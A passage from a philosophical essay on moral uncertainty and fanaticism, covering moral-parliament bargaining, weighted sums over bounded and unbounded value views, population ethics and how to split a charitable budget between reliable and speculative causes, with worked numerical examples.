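A participant in the 2014 discussion suggested that delegates make such deals by trading small chances of getting their way. This makes it easy to work out how much the square-root delegate must give up to secure A. Under proportional chances, the log delegates already have a 99% chance of B, which is worth about 13.5 units to them. The square-root delegate can offer to give up its 1% chance in other disputes. If another dispute matters as much to the log delegates as this one, that offer is worth 0.137 units to them, enough for them to give A one more percentage point of chance here. To make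 A certain, the square-root delegate has to give way in 99 such disputes.

At that price the log delegates only break even. If the fallback for each view is to lose every dispute, the Nash solution selects A as soon as there are 99 others. If the fallback is the lottery, the log delegates take nearly all the benefit of the deal because they have nearly all the bargaining power, and A wins outright only with about 9,900 others. (Both figures assume that the other disputes hardly matter on the square-root view.)

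One life probably does not contain even 99. Both delegates prefer more negentropy to less, so they disagree only about gambles. On the log view, most gambles in an ordinary life matter far less than a million-fold gain in wealth. Ord also suggested letting delegates bargain over all conceivable situations, which would give them plenty to trade. But someone would then have to decide how much each imaginary situation counts, and equalising variances over all possible options raised the same difficulty.

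Dai had assumed that this was the person's only decision. He added that even with future decisions to trade, a square-root delegate representing a credence of only $10^{-10}$ would have very little chance of offering enough to secure A, although the weighted sum would still favour A. The delegate would have to give up its say in about ten billion equally important disputes. Someone who made 100 decisions a day for 80 years would make about three million, and even if every one were such a dispute, A's chance would reach only 0.03%.

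Ord didn't think bargaining was needed here. He said that he and Bostrom had always been tempted to treat moral and factual uncertainty the same way wherever possible, and that in this case they would "simply multiply it out". They reserved bargaining for theories that seem impossible to compare, such as when weighing happiness under utilitarianism against a broken promise under Kantianism. Even there, they saw it as a way to get the hard cases mostly right, and didn't think it was likely to be the one correct method. Dai said he was perhaps more supportive of bargaining than they were.

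Ord's distinction between when to multiply and when to bargain is sensible, but it is not obvious which method suits Dai's problem. Someone who thinks her experience of small gains settles the common scale for her two views can follow Ord and multiply. But if she finds the exchange rate between them as obscure as the one between happiness and promises, she has Ord's reason for bargaining, even though both views are about negentropy.

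### Paying to find out which view is right

A commenter on Dai's post raised a different objection to the parliament, saying that working out one's own values is worth vast resources, but delegates would never spend much to discover which view is correct. People can't expect evidence to move their credence in a particular direction, because they would then already have reason to change it. In Dai's problem, a perfect test has a 99% chance of raising credence in the log view to 1 and a 1% chance of lowering it to 0, so on average it stays at 0.99. To a delegate, the test is like a button that randomly raises some parties' vote shares and lowers others'.

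The random dictator shows why the delegates are indifferent to the test. Without the test, she has a 99% chance of doing B and a 1% chance of doing A. The test leaves those odds unchanged, since she then does B if the log view turns out to be true and A if the square-root view does. From her point of view the test is still an improvement, because she does A exactly when A is right. But a log delegate counts A as a loss of 13.7 units even then, so it cares only about the odds of A.

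Under majority rule, the log delegates would oppose the test even if it were free. They are certain to get B without it, and the test gives them a 1% chance of losing the vote. That risk lowers their expected utility by 0.137 units, and they would give up as much as 13% of the person's wealth to avoid it.

As a repair, the commenter proposed that each delegate predict test results on the assumption that its own view is correct. Another participant asked whether this settled the conclusion in advance. The commenter answered that it would if delegates could claim any result as support, but they would only make different predictions before the tests. The person would still use her own credences to revise the delegates' vote shares.

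| Procedure | Value of a perfect test to the log delegates, using the person's credences | Value if they expect it to confirm their view |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | −0.137 | 0 |
| Random dictator | 0 | 0.137 |

With the repair, both sides welcome the test under a random dictator. The log delegates expect B's chance to rise from 99% to 100%, and the square-root delegate expects A's to rise from 1% to 100%. Under majority rule, however, the log delegates still wouldn't give up anything for the test, because they expect to win with or without it. The square-root delegate would have to concede something on another issue to get their support.

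The weighted sum doesn't need a repair. Without a test, the person chooses A. If she learns that the log view is right, which she thinks is 99% likely, she switches to B and gains about 13.68 units. If she learns that the square-root view is right, she stays with A and gains nothing. Knowing the true function is therefore worth $0.99\times13.68\approx13.5$ log units to her, about a hundred times what the repaired log delegates would give up for it.

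But this doesn't support devoting vast resources to the question. With Dai's units, A has a weighted lead of $2\times10^{43}$ from the square-root view, so she should refuse the test if it would reduce A's effect by even one part in $10^{42}$. She should also refuse to give up more than about $6\times10^{-31}$ of her share of the solar system for it. The test has positive value in the sum, but when a function she hardly believes determines almost the whole total, finding out that it is false adds very little by comparison. If both functions were scaled from 0 to 1, she would choose B without the test, and the test would be worth only about $2\times10^{-17}$ of that range.

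### Bargaining compared with adding

Ord had another reason to multiply where possible. He said that when people depart from maximising expected value, one can usually find cases where their behaviour looks wrong, for example because someone could lead them through a series of choices that leaves them worse off by their own standards. Dai doubted that this could happen with bargaining, since the delegates would foresee it and choose a different solution.

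That depends on whether they can settle all the choices together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who divides her credence equally between utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give \$1 million either to local homeless people or to work on preventing human extinction. The first number in each cell is the utilitarian value of the combination and the second is its common-sense value:

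| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent extinction | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help the homeless | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If the delegates bargain over both choices together, each side wins the one it cares about more, and the result is worth 9 on both views. If they bargain over the choices separately, Jenny tosses a fair coin for each. All four combinations are then equally likely, and the expected value is 0 on both views. So the way she happens to group her decisions can make the expected outcome much worse on every view she takes seriously.

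Newberry and Ord accept that their parliament has the same problem. It disappears only if the delegates settle every decision of a lifetime in one session, and nobody could work out the result. They also show that pairwise votes can go in a circle. If three equally credible theories rank the options A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B, two thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

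Uncertainty about curvature alone is less likely to produce such a voting cycle. If one view prefers the longer shot of two gambles with the same losing outcome, every less curved view prefers it too. The delegates with the median curvature therefore win every vote between two such gambles, and their preferences don't form a cycle.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise another objection to Nash bargaining. Maximising the product is the same as maximising the credence-weighted average of the logarithms of the views' expected gains. A person who does this is cautious about which view is true but not about what will happen. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine a donor who is unsure whether helping poor people or animals does more good. Many such donors want to split the money. The Nash solution allows a split but rates a weighted coin toss for the whole sum as equally good, which donors who want to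 split would not usually be happy with.

They tentatively conclude that bargaining is worse than at least one version of the weighted sum. The version they mainly have in mind sets the common scale by giving each view's values an equal spread. Applied to A and B alone, that version also favours B at a credence of 1%, so their conclusion doesn't support choosing A. They say that fanaticism is the most plausible reason to resist their conclusion. Bargaining is somewhat less prone to fanaticism than the weighted sum, though they are not sure that fanaticism is a mistake.

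Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, do resist it. In their model, each view owns a share of the person's resources in proportion to her credence in it, and trades only if it gains. When resources can't be divided, each view instead gets a proportional chance of deciding by lottery. The delegates can still agree in advance on what the winner will do. In one of their cases, a person must choose how to protect 10 giraffes and 20 canaries in two flooding mine shafts. One view counts the animals equally and the other counts a canary as a quarter of a giraffe. Blocking neither shaft saves 6 giraffes and 12 canaries, which is worth 18 on the first view and 9 on the second. Drawing lots over which shaft to block would be worth only 15 and 7.5, so both views agree to block neither.

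When the views can't agree, as with A and B, Kaczmarek and colleagues say the person could either hold the lottery and act on the result or take the option most likely to win it. Under the first approach, someone with 10% credence that she should push a man in front of a trolley to save two others should push him with a probability of 10%, which one co-author finds plausible and another finds wildly unattractive. Under the second, the person in Dai's problem does B, as she would under a simple majority.

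Kaczmarek and colleagues answer Jenny's problem by saying that the delegates should bargain over all the plans a person can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide about the killing and the money together, so she should let the two die and give to the work on extinction. Nobody can decide now on a complete plan for the rest of her life, so the delegates don't have to bargain over one. Kaczmarek and colleagues add that the weighted sum has a similar problem when the common scale comes from equalising the views' spread.

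This deals well with Jenny, but it makes the answer to Dai's problem depend on how many gambles a person can commit to at once. Someone who can commit to a hundred large gambles together gives the square-root delegate enough to trade for Project A. Someone with the same credences who faces the same gambles, but can decide on only one at a time, should do B. This is odd, because how far ahead someone can plan seems to have little to do with how valuable a universe-sized prize would be.

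## A vast future population: limited and unlimited views of value

Value has no upper limit on either the log view or the square-root view, so both favour a long shot if its prize is large enough. Many people think the value of some goods is limited, so that beyond a certain point more of them adds almost nothing. If a person is unsure whether value has a limit, even a small credence that it doesn't can lead her to accept gambles she would otherwise refuse however large the prize.

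Suppose she can secure $10^{10}$ good lives for certain, or take a 1-in-1,000 chance of $10^{16}$ good lives and otherwise get none. On the linear view, every good life adds the same amount, so $n$ lives are worth $n$. On the limited view, they are worth

$$10^{10}\left(1-e^{-n/10^{10}}\right),$$

which is close to $n$ while $n$ is small and never exceeds $10^{10}$. The two functions have equal slopes at zero, so the views agree about the value of the first life.

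| | Linear view | Limited view | Weighted sum, 1% credence in the linear view |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{10}$ lives for certain | $10^{10}$ | $6.3\times10^9$ | $6.4\times10^9$ |
| 1-in-1,000 chance of $10^{16}$ lives | $10^{13}$ | $10^7$ | $1.0\times10^{11}$ |

With a credence of 1% in the linear view, the long shot is about 16 times as good as the safe option. The break-even credence is about 0.06%. As in the earlier problems, these figures depend on the common scale. If both views assigned the same total value to $10^{16}$ lives, instead of the same value to the first life, the break-even credence would be 99.8%.

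On the limited view alone, the safe option already provides 63% of the greatest possible value, so no prize can make up for a chance of winning below 63%. A credence of 1% in the linear view removes that minimum, even though she is still 99% sure that value has a ceiling. If the chance $p$ is small, she needs a prize of about $6.4\times10^{11}/p$ lives, which is about 64 times the $10^{10}/p$ needed by someone certain of the linear view. This ratio stays the same however small $p$ is.

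### Why the total view takes over

In population ethics, the linear view is an instance of the total view, which values an outcome by adding up everyone's well-being. When all lives are equally good, the limited view is an instance of a variable value view, on which each extra person adds less value than the one before. In *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, Greaves and Ord (2017) ask what someone should choose under the weighted sum if she divides her credence among these and several other views.

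In their simplest case, one more person comes into existence with a life that is worth living but below the average. The views disagree about whether this is an improvement:

| View | What gives an outcome its value | Effect of the extra person as the existing population grows |
|---|---|---|
| Total | The sum of well-being | Stays equal to her well-being |
| Average | Average well-being | Shrinks towards zero |
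| Variable value | Average well-being times a function of population size that levels off | Shrinks towards zero |
| Presentism | The well-being of people who already exist | Zero |
| Necessitarianism | The well-being of people who will exist whatever one chooses | Zero |

Suppose the average well-being is 50 and the new person's is 10. On the total view, adding her increases the value of the outcome by 10. On the average view, it lowers the value by 40 divided by the new number of people. With a credence of 1% in the total view and 99% in the average view, and their units treated as equal, adding her raises the credence-weighted average once the existing population exceeds 395. Someone who thinks the average view deserves a larger scale can multiply its values by a million, but this only raises the threshold to about 396 million people. For any fixed exchange rate and any credence above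 zero in the total view, there is a population large enough that the weighted average favours adding her.

A person who divides her credence between the total and average views and uses the weighted sum tends to agree with the average view when the population is small and with the total view when it is large. This reverses the intuition, which many people share, that adding someone with a below-average life improves a small population but makes a large one worse. Philosophers devised variable value views partly to fit that intuition.

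Greaves and Ord reach the same conclusion about the risk of extinction and about settling other planets. For example, suppose a policy would raise the well-being of each of 8 billion living people by 1% of a good life, but add one in a million to the chance that there are no later generations. On presentism, the policy is an improvement. On the total view, it also brings an expected loss of a millionth of the value of all future lives. Suppose an agent has a credence of 1% in the total view and the rest in presentism, and both views give a living person's well-being the same value. The weighted sum then favours rejecting the policy if it puts more than $8\times10^{15}$ good future lives at risk. This is the cautious choice, but the calculation is the same as for a long shot, since she gives up a sure gain for a small change in the probability of a vast population.

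The result assumes that the theories assign amounts of value to outcomes, that these amounts are comparable between theories, and that the exchange rates stay fixed as the population grows. The last condition excludes a scale that she recalculates for each decision. Greaves and Ord also leave out theories that can't rank some pairs of outcomes or that rank outcomes in a circle. They say this is a real restriction, because serious philosophers hold such theories and a reasonable person should probably give them some credence, but nobody knows how to include them properly.

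Critical-level views, on which an extra life is an improvement only if its well-being exceeds some positive level, change the result in a different way. They assign a fixed loss to adding a person below that level, however large the population. If someone has equal credence in the total view and in a critical-level view with a threshold of 20, and uses the same units for both, her weighted sum has a threshold of 10. So strictly speaking, she follows a critical-level view when populations are very large, though Greaves and Ord think this makes little practical difference.

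Greaves and Ord also think it very plausible that actual populations are large enough for the effect to occur, though this depends on how one sets the exchange rates. Some readers will take that as a reason to reject the weighted sum, and Greaves and Ord have some sympathy with them.

### What the ceiling applies to

In *No Easy Eutopia* (Forethought, 2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill compare linear and bounded views to ask how hard it would be to achieve a future close to the best possible. They set aside unbounded views on which value grows less than proportionally, such as the log and square-root views, because they find them less plausible than bounded ones.

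They accept that linear views can seem fanatical. Their example compares a guaranteed utopia confined to the solar system with a gamble that offers a 0.001% chance of a nearly ideal future and extinction otherwise. On a linear view the gamble is far better, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. This is one motive for thinking value has a ceiling, but they argue that most views with a ceiling behave much like linear ones in practice.

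Their main reason concerns views that limit the value of the whole universe. The universe is probably so large that humanity can change its total value only slightly. A smooth curve is almost straight over a small enough interval, so value would be close to linear within the range that humanity can affect.

Whether this works depends on the shape of the curve. Suppose $n$ good lives are worth $10^{10}\,n/(n+10^{10})$. This curve has the same ceiling and the same slope at zero as the limited view. If the universe already contains $10^{30}$ good lives elsewhere, the curve beyond that point is so nearly straight that $10^{16}$ further lives are worth almost exactly a million times as much as $10^{10}$, and the long shot is better. On the exponential formula, however, lives elsewhere reduce the value of all further lives by the same factor, so the safe option remains 632 times as good as the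 long shot no matter how many lives exist elsewhere.

The weighted sum favours the long shot in both cases, if the slopes still match at zero. The exponential view still ranks the options the same way, but it loses almost all its influence on the sum. If only $10^{11}$ good lives already count towards the ceiling, the break-even credence in the linear view falls from 0.06% to about 0.000003%.

A person who wants the ceiling to protect her from long shots therefore has to apply it to the difference that humanity makes, or match the slopes at the universe's present population. Forethought considers the first option and asks how such a view combines good and bad things. If it applies a ceiling to each separately and then subtracts, using the exponential formula for both, $10^{16}$ lives of which one in a million is bad are worth about $3.7\times10^9$, because the good lives reach their ceiling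 while the $10^{10}$ bad ones still count heavily. A population of $10^{10}$ with the same proportion of bad lives is worth $6.3\times10^9$, so the smaller population would be better even if both were certain. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it is more natural to limit good and bad things separately, and they find a view that subtracts the bad first quite implausible for other reasons.

### From a small chance to an arbitrarily small one

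The prize of $10^{16}$ lives is large but finite, and a chance of one in a thousand isn't negligible. Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*, lets the chance shrink and the prize grow without limit. The pseudonymous blogger argues that anyone with some credence in fanaticism should mostly act as a fanatic. He assumes a credence of one quarter in each of four views, which combine two claims about value (it has a ceiling or it doesn't) with two claims about risk (maximise expected utility, or ignore very small probabilities). He then describes five deals, each of which pays out only if one of the views is true:

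| Deal | View on which it pays | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| A | No ceiling, maximise expected utility | 500 billion units of value |
| B | Ceiling, maximise expected utility | 50,000 units |
| C | Ceiling, ignore tiny probabilities | 50,000 units |
| D | No ceiling, maximise expected utility | A 1-in-a-googolplex chance of infinite value |
| E | No ceiling, ignore tiny probabilities | 50,000 units |

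(A googol is $10^{100}$, and a googolplex is 10 to the power of a googol.) The argument has four steps:

1. Deal A is better than B, C or E, because it is as likely to pay out and pays ten million times as much.
2. Deal D is better than A. Both pay only if value has no ceiling and one should maximise expected utility, and in that case any chance of infinite value is better than a finite amount.
3. By transitivity, D is better than B, C and E. Only a fanatic would value D so highly, so a person with these credences should choose as a fanatic would.
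4. A much lower credence in fanaticism makes no difference. If it is one in 10 billion, a deal F that offers a 1-in-a-googol chance of infinite value on that view is still better than D, and so better than the rest.

The second step doesn't compare units across views, since A and D have value on the same view and none on the others. It does use infinite value, which violates the Continuity axiom in Riedener's argument for adding utilities. But a finite prize would also work, because a view with no upper limit on value always has some prize whose expected value at that probability exceeds 500 billion units.

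Step four is less careful because it compares a deal offered to someone whose credence is one in 10 billion with a deal offered to someone whose credence is one quarter, and nobody has both credences at once. The simplest fix is to repeat the first three steps with the lower credence and a larger payment in deal A.

The first step matters most, and it assumes that a unit of value on one view is worth about as much as a unit on another. This is reasonable if the linear and limited views agree about the value of the first life. But if they agree about the total value of $10^{18}$ lives, one unit on the limited view is worth $10^8$ units on the linear view, and B is better than A. Raising A's payoff from 500 billion to 500 trillion would make A better again. The argument therefore requires only that some finite amount of value on the unlimited view outweighs whatever the safe deals offer, even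 if the units aren't equal. Anyone who uses the weighted sum with a fixed scale has to accept that premise.

Michael O'Connor objected in a comment that the argument treats value as something one can count, like identical apples. Two apples and two pears can't be added together until someone decides how to convert one into the other. In his opinion, people judge the importance of an act or the excellence of a life without measuring it. He added that even if each theory did use numbers, nothing would put those numbers on a common scale.

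Bentham's Bulldog replied that he doesn't need interchangeable units. He argued that one can judge that creating 10 trillion happy people if value has no ceiling is better than creating 10,000 if value has one, and that a 1-in-a-googol chance of infinitely many people if value has no ceiling is better still. (He wrote "10 trillion suffering people", presumably by mistake.)

This answers the point about units well, since a person can compare two things without a formula for converting one into the other. But it relies on a judgement about a mixed case that O'Connor may not share. Bentham's Bulldog lists only two ways out, giving up transitivity or saying that B is better than A, and someone who finds the two prospects impossible to compare doesn't have to do either. He allows that a non-fanatical view with incommensurable units might escape the argument, and he doesn't claim that consequentialism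 dominates duty-based theories in this way.

*A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2020) reaches a similar conclusion without comparing amounts of value across theories. It calls fanaticism "recklessness". Under assumptions like Riedener's, Harsanyi's theorem implies that a person's overall utility function is a sum of her theories' functions, each multiplied by some positive number. If one of these functions is unbounded, the sum is too (except in odd cases where two theories cancel out exactly), so she must be reckless, however small that function's multiplier is.

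This argument is more secure, but it covers less. It applies to theories with a ceiling but not to theories that ignore tiny probabilities, because these don't rank options by expected utility. Beckstead and Thomas also note that it may fail if theories are so hard to compare that a person's preferences have many gaps. Nor does it establish how large the prize must be. If the linear and limited views assign the same total value to $10^{16}$ lives, someone with 1% credence in the linear view needs a prize of about $6\times10^{20}$ lives to accept a 1-in-1,000 chance. She is reckless in principle, but she should turn down the long shot from the start of this section.

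### Borrowing a remedy from decision theory

MacAskill and colleagues accept that the weighted sum is prone to fanaticism, but reply that ordinary expected value theory has the same problem, so a solution there will probably work here too. In *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, Baker (2024) finds that none of the available solutions transfers easily.

One response is to insist that utility functions have a ceiling. This may be defensible for a person's own utility, but someone unsure about ethics can't impose a ceiling on the theories she is considering. She has some credence in the total view, which has no ceiling. Baker cites the philosopher Bradley Monton's point that one can always add more orphans to the calculation, and that the well-being of each matters as much as that of the others.

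Another is to give small probabilities less than their full weight, as in the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk. Squaring each probability of getting at least a given amount of value makes the long shot in this section much worse than the safe option, but a prize of about $6.3\times10^{19}$ lives would make it better again. Baker's general point is that a larger prize can compensate for any adjusted probability that is still above zero.

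Baker finds a third remedy more plausible. It keeps each theory's values but caps them when the person combines the theories. In his example, a person has a credence of 0.99999 in a moderate theory and 0.00001 in a fanatical one. The first option is worth 10 on the moderate theory and 5 on the fanatical one, and the second is worth 5 and 1,000,000. The weighted sum is about 10 for the first and 15 for the second, so she should choose the second. If she first converts each value $x$ into $100\tanh(x/100)$, which never exceeds 100, the sums are about 9.97 and 5, so she should choose the first.

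His first objection is that the ceiling hides large differences between theories when a lot is at stake on both. Suppose one act is worth 100,000 on a theory with a credence of 49%, another is worth 10,000 on a rival with a credence of 51%, and each act is worth nothing on the other theory. After conversion both are worth almost exactly 100, so she follows the rival, although ten times as much is at stake on the first theory.

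The other objection is that she should also be unsure whether this caution is right. Suppose she has some credence in choosing by the plain weighted sum. As the fanatical theory's stakes grow, the plain method assigns increasing importance to following that theory, while the cautious method's numbers barely change. Weighing the two methods by how much is at stake on each would bring the fanaticism back. Baker admits there is no accepted theory for such cases. He suggests a defender could say that a person should follow the correct decision theory even if she doesn't know which one it is. That seems an uncomfortable position for someone who turned to the weighted sum because she didn't know which theory of value was correct.

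Perhaps she can instead exclude theories she knows are false. Some philosophers let people ignore possibilities they know are false, even if their credence in them isn't quite zero, and a person plausibly knows that a stranger who promises astronomical rewards is lying. Baker replies that nobody has this kind of knowledge that every high-stakes moral theory is false. Multiplying all the stakes in a theory by a billion changes neither its verdicts nor its explanations, so it is hard to see what would count as knowing which version is wrong.

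That leaves statistical normalisation, such as equalising the variance of the theories. With two options, it makes a person follow the more likely view, as it did in Dai's problem. Baker illustrates the drawback with someone who divides her credence equally between Peter Singer's very demanding view of what we owe the distant poor and Dudeism, a mock religion, based on the film *The Big Lebowski*, that advises people to take it easy. Normalisation gives the two views equal influence, though it seems obvious that she should put far more of her resources into helping others.

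Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, proposes a different remedy, which changes what goes into the weighted sum. He observes that decision theory is normally about how people should pursue their own ends, yet the values in the sum all come from moral theories. He proposes that a person instead ask how much she would want each option if a given theory were true. Someone can then accept that $10^{16}$ lives are worth a million times as much as $10^{10}$ on the linear view without wanting them a million times as much. If she would want them only 500 times as much, the long shot is worse than the safe option even if the linear view is true. This avoids the need for a scale that belongs to the theories themselves. It offers less help to someone who wants her desires to match the moral stakes, because she will want the larger population in proportion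 to its size.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

The most direct way to resist a long shot is to treat a small enough probability as zero. Beckstead and Thomas argue that the usual form of this proposal is hopeless, because any outcome can be divided more finely. A person who expects one more year of happy life can describe it as a trillion slightly different possible years, each with a probability below the threshold. She would then have to ignore them all.

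They construct a better version, which they call tail discounting. A person ranks an option's possible outcomes from worst to best and disregards both extremes, except to break ties. For example, she might disregard the best outcomes that together have a probability of at most one in 100,000, and the worst outcomes up to the same limit.

If she has a credence of 1% in the linear view, the probability that this view is true and the gamble pays off is $0.01\times0.001$, or one in 100,000, which is exactly that threshold. If she applies tail discounting to both kinds of uncertainty together, she disregards this possibility and finds the safe option about 640 times as good as the long shot. If her credence were 1.1%, the possibility would count in full, and the long shot would be about 17 times as good as the safe option. Beckstead and Thomas point out that any precise threshold produces jumps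 like this, although they suggest that a vague threshold might make them less objectionable.

Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, apply a similar idea to theories. They define an aggregation rule as fanatical at a level $k$ if, whatever theories a person starts with, one can add others with a total credence of at most $k$ that override the original theories and determine her ranking of the options. They prove that the weighted sum is fanatical at every level above zero, as is the maximin rule.

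Szabo and colleagues propose two alternatives, both of which assume that the theories already have a common scale. For each option, the trimmed mean removes the theories that value it most and least, up to a total credence of $k$ at each end, and averages the rest. They prove that this method isn't fanatical at level $k$ or below, but is at any higher level. The highest median ranks options by the middle value, with theories weighted by credence, and isn't fanatical at any level below one half.

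With a 5% trim, someone with a credence of 1% in the linear view leaves it out when valuing both options and chooses the safe one. At a credence of 6%, she keeps the linear view in full, and the long shot is about 92 times as good as the safe option. The median follows any view with more than half her credence, however much is at stake on the others, which Szabo and colleagues concede may be a serious drawback. They expect moderate trimming to be the best compromise.

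But their trimmed mean has a more serious defect, because it removes whole theories and may remove different ones for different options. Take three theories and a 10% trim:

| | Theory 1 (credence 10%) | Theory 2 (30%) | Theory 3 (60%) | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option X | 20 | 5.1 | 10.1 | 8.43 |
| Option Y | 9.9 | 5 | 10 | 8.49 |

Option X is better than Y on every theory, yet the rule ranks Y higher. Theory 1 gives X its highest value, so the rule removes that theory when assessing X but keeps it when assessing Y. Removing exactly 10% of her credence from each end, splitting a theory where necessary, would solve this problem. It would also remove the jump at the threshold, because the linear view's influence would grow gradually once her credence in it passed the trimmed amount.

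### The cost of refusing every long shot

Any procedure that turns down all sufficiently long shots has a drawback, which Beckstead and Thomas illustrate with a dying woman who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to replace it with a ticket for ten years that works with a probability of 0.999. He then offers 100 years with a probability of $0.999^2$, and keeps multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each trade looks excellent. After 50,000 trades, she has a ticket for $10^{50{,}000}$ years with less than one chance in $10^{21}$ of working, and she will almost certainly die at once.

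If each trade is an improvement and betterness is transitive, the last ticket is better than the first. To avoid that conclusion, one must give up transitivity or accept what Beckstead and Thomas call timidity. On a timid view, for some prize and some probability of winning it, no larger prize can make up for a slight reduction in the probability.

If the devil's tickets were for good lives instead of years, someone certain of the limited view would make eleven trades, reach a 98.9% chance of $10^{11}$ lives, and refuse the twelfth. Someone with 1% credence in the linear view would make all 50,000. If her credence were only $10^{-30}$, she would refuse the twelfth trade when the devil offered it by itself, but would accept all 50,000 as a package.

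Beckstead and Thomas describe a case in which timidity is harder to defend than refusing the twelfth trade. A raffle gives a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. An improved version saves 10,000, except that its machinery fails in 1% of the winning cases, and then it saves only 999. The next saves 100,000, or 998 if the machinery fails. If the raffle is won, each version will almost certainly save ten times as many people as the one before, and at worst it will save one fewer. After 1,000 steps, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving $10^{1{,}003}$ lives and saves nobody if the machinery fails. On a view that is timid about this case, the last version is no better than the original, so at least one step can't have been an improvement.

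Timidity can also make distant events matter in strange ways. Suppose that with some probability $p$ a remote galaxy contains $3\times10^{11}$ good lives. One project would create a trillion times as many lives here if those lives exist. Another would create $3\times10^{11}$ lives if they don't, but its chance of success is only a trillionth of $p$. If the limited view applies to the universe as a whole, the second project is about ten times as good, because the lives in the remote galaxy would already bring total value so close to its limit that the first project could add very little. Applying the limit to humanity's own contribution instead avoids this case.

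A ceiling doesn't reliably keep a person away from long shots either. In another of Beckstead and Thomas's examples, people live in a utopia, and their records show that earlier generations lived equally well. There is a remote chance that someone falsified the records and the past was terrible. One policy would modestly help everyone alive if the records are true, while another would help only a few people, and only if the records are false. If the past was good, the world is already so close to the ceiling that helping everyone adds almost nothing, so a timid view can favour the policy that almost certainly helps nobody.

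A limit looks even worse for suffering. If $10^{10}$ people suffering for a year is already almost as bad as any amount of suffering can be, then a coin toss that risks making $10^{80}$ people suffer is better than one that risks making $10^{10}$ suffer, provided that the first toss gives one person a second enjoyable day if the coin lands the other way.

Recklessness has its own problems. A reckless person must violate at least one very plausible dominance principle. Beckstead and Thomas construct a version of the St. Petersburg game that, on a reckless view, is better than every one of its possible results, although it must end in one of them. They also show that, given a weak dominance principle and transitivity, a reckless person should prefer any chance of an infinite good to the certainty of any finite good.

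They doubt this would change many present decisions, since helping humanity to survive and flourish may be the best way to pursue both finite and infinite goods. But they imagine a distant civilisation that has become almost sure that infinite value is impossible. It can build an extremely good but finite utopia, or spend its resources looking for a way to achieve infinite value. If its members were obsessed with infinite value, they would probably spend nearly everything on the research and continue as their hopes faded, stopping only if they became completely certain it couldn't succeed.

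## A charitable budget split between reliable and speculative work

The person in Dai's problem has to choose one project, but a donor can divide her budget. She might give some of it to reliable work, such as preventing malaria, and the rest to speculative work that will probably achieve nothing but could affect an enormous number of lives.

She could split the money because of diminishing returns to spending or because of curvature in the value of outcomes. Returns diminish when a cause runs out of good opportunities, so that a second million dollars saves fewer lives than the first. This can happen even if every life counts equally. Value is curved if each additional life saved adds less value than the one before, regardless of what it costs to save.

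### How far diminishing returns spread a budget

Suppose returns to each cause grow with the square root of spending, and a unit of return is worth $a$ times as much in the speculative cause as in the reliable one. This ratio already takes account of the chance of success and the donor's credence in each view of value. If the speculative cause gets a share $s$ of the budget, the total value is proportional to

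$$a\sqrt{s}+\sqrt{1-s}.$$

At the best split, one more dollar adds the same value in either cause, so

$$\frac{a}{2\sqrt{s}}=\frac{1}{2\sqrt{1-s}},\qquad s=\frac{a^2}{a^2+1}.$$

| $a$ | Best share for the speculative cause | Gain over giving it everything |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 41% |
| 3 | 90% | 5.4% |
| 10 | 99% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 99.9999% | 0.00005% |

Diminishing returns therefore justify a substantial split only when the weighted values are close. If $a$ is above about 2.4, an even split is worse than giving the speculative cause everything. Returns that diminish faster make little difference. If returns grew only with the logarithm of spending, the speculative cause's best share would be $a/(a+1)$, which is 99.9% at $a=1{,}000$.

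When the values are close, though, the split is very sensitive to them. Raising $a$ from 0.3 to 3 moves the speculative share from 8% to 90%. A tenfold change in either the common scale or the estimated chance of success would do this.

The formula describes everyone's combined spending on the two causes. A \$1,000 donation to a cause that already receives millions hardly changes what the next dollar achieves there, so the donor should usually give the full amount to whichever cause is better at current funding levels.

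### What curvature does to the split

Now suppose returns to spending don't diminish. If the donor spends the whole budget on reliable work, it does 1 unit of good for certain. If she spends it on speculative work, it has a 1% chance of doing $R$ units and otherwise does nothing. If she values every unit equally, she should give everything to the speculative work once $R$ is above 100.

On the log view, applied to the good her money does, she maximises

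$$0.01\ln(1-s+sR)+0.99\ln(1-s),$$

and the best share is $(0.01R-1)/(R-1)$. This never reaches 1%, however large the prize. The table compares it with the best shares for a donor with a 1% credence in the square-root view and for one who is certain of that view. The two functions have equal slopes at 1 unit of good.

| $R$ | Log view | 1% credence in the square-root view | Square-root view |
|---|---|---|---|
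| $10^3$ | 0.90% | 0.92% | 9.2% |
| $10^6$ | 1.0% | 2.5% | 99% |
| $10^8$ | 1.0% | 39% | 99.99% |
| $10^{10}$ | 1.0% | 91% | 99.9999% |

Splitting the budget reduces the effect of a small credence in the square-root view but doesn't remove it. If the prize is large enough, a view the donor almost rejects still leads her to give most of her money to work that has a 99% chance of failing.

An altruist may also be wrong to apply either function to the good she does herself, since a child with malaria matters no less when she has already helped other children. If she applies them instead to all the good in the world, Moorhouse and MacAskill's point about small changes to a large total holds for her money too, and she has little reason to split the budget.

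### Worldview diversification

Coefficient Giving is a large philanthropic funder that announced in November 2025 that it was dropping the name Open Philanthropy (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It directed more than \$1 billion in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). It divides its resources between causes that look best on very different assumptions, a practice it calls worldview diversification. A worldview here is a set of debatable beliefs about values, facts and methods that favours one kind of giving.

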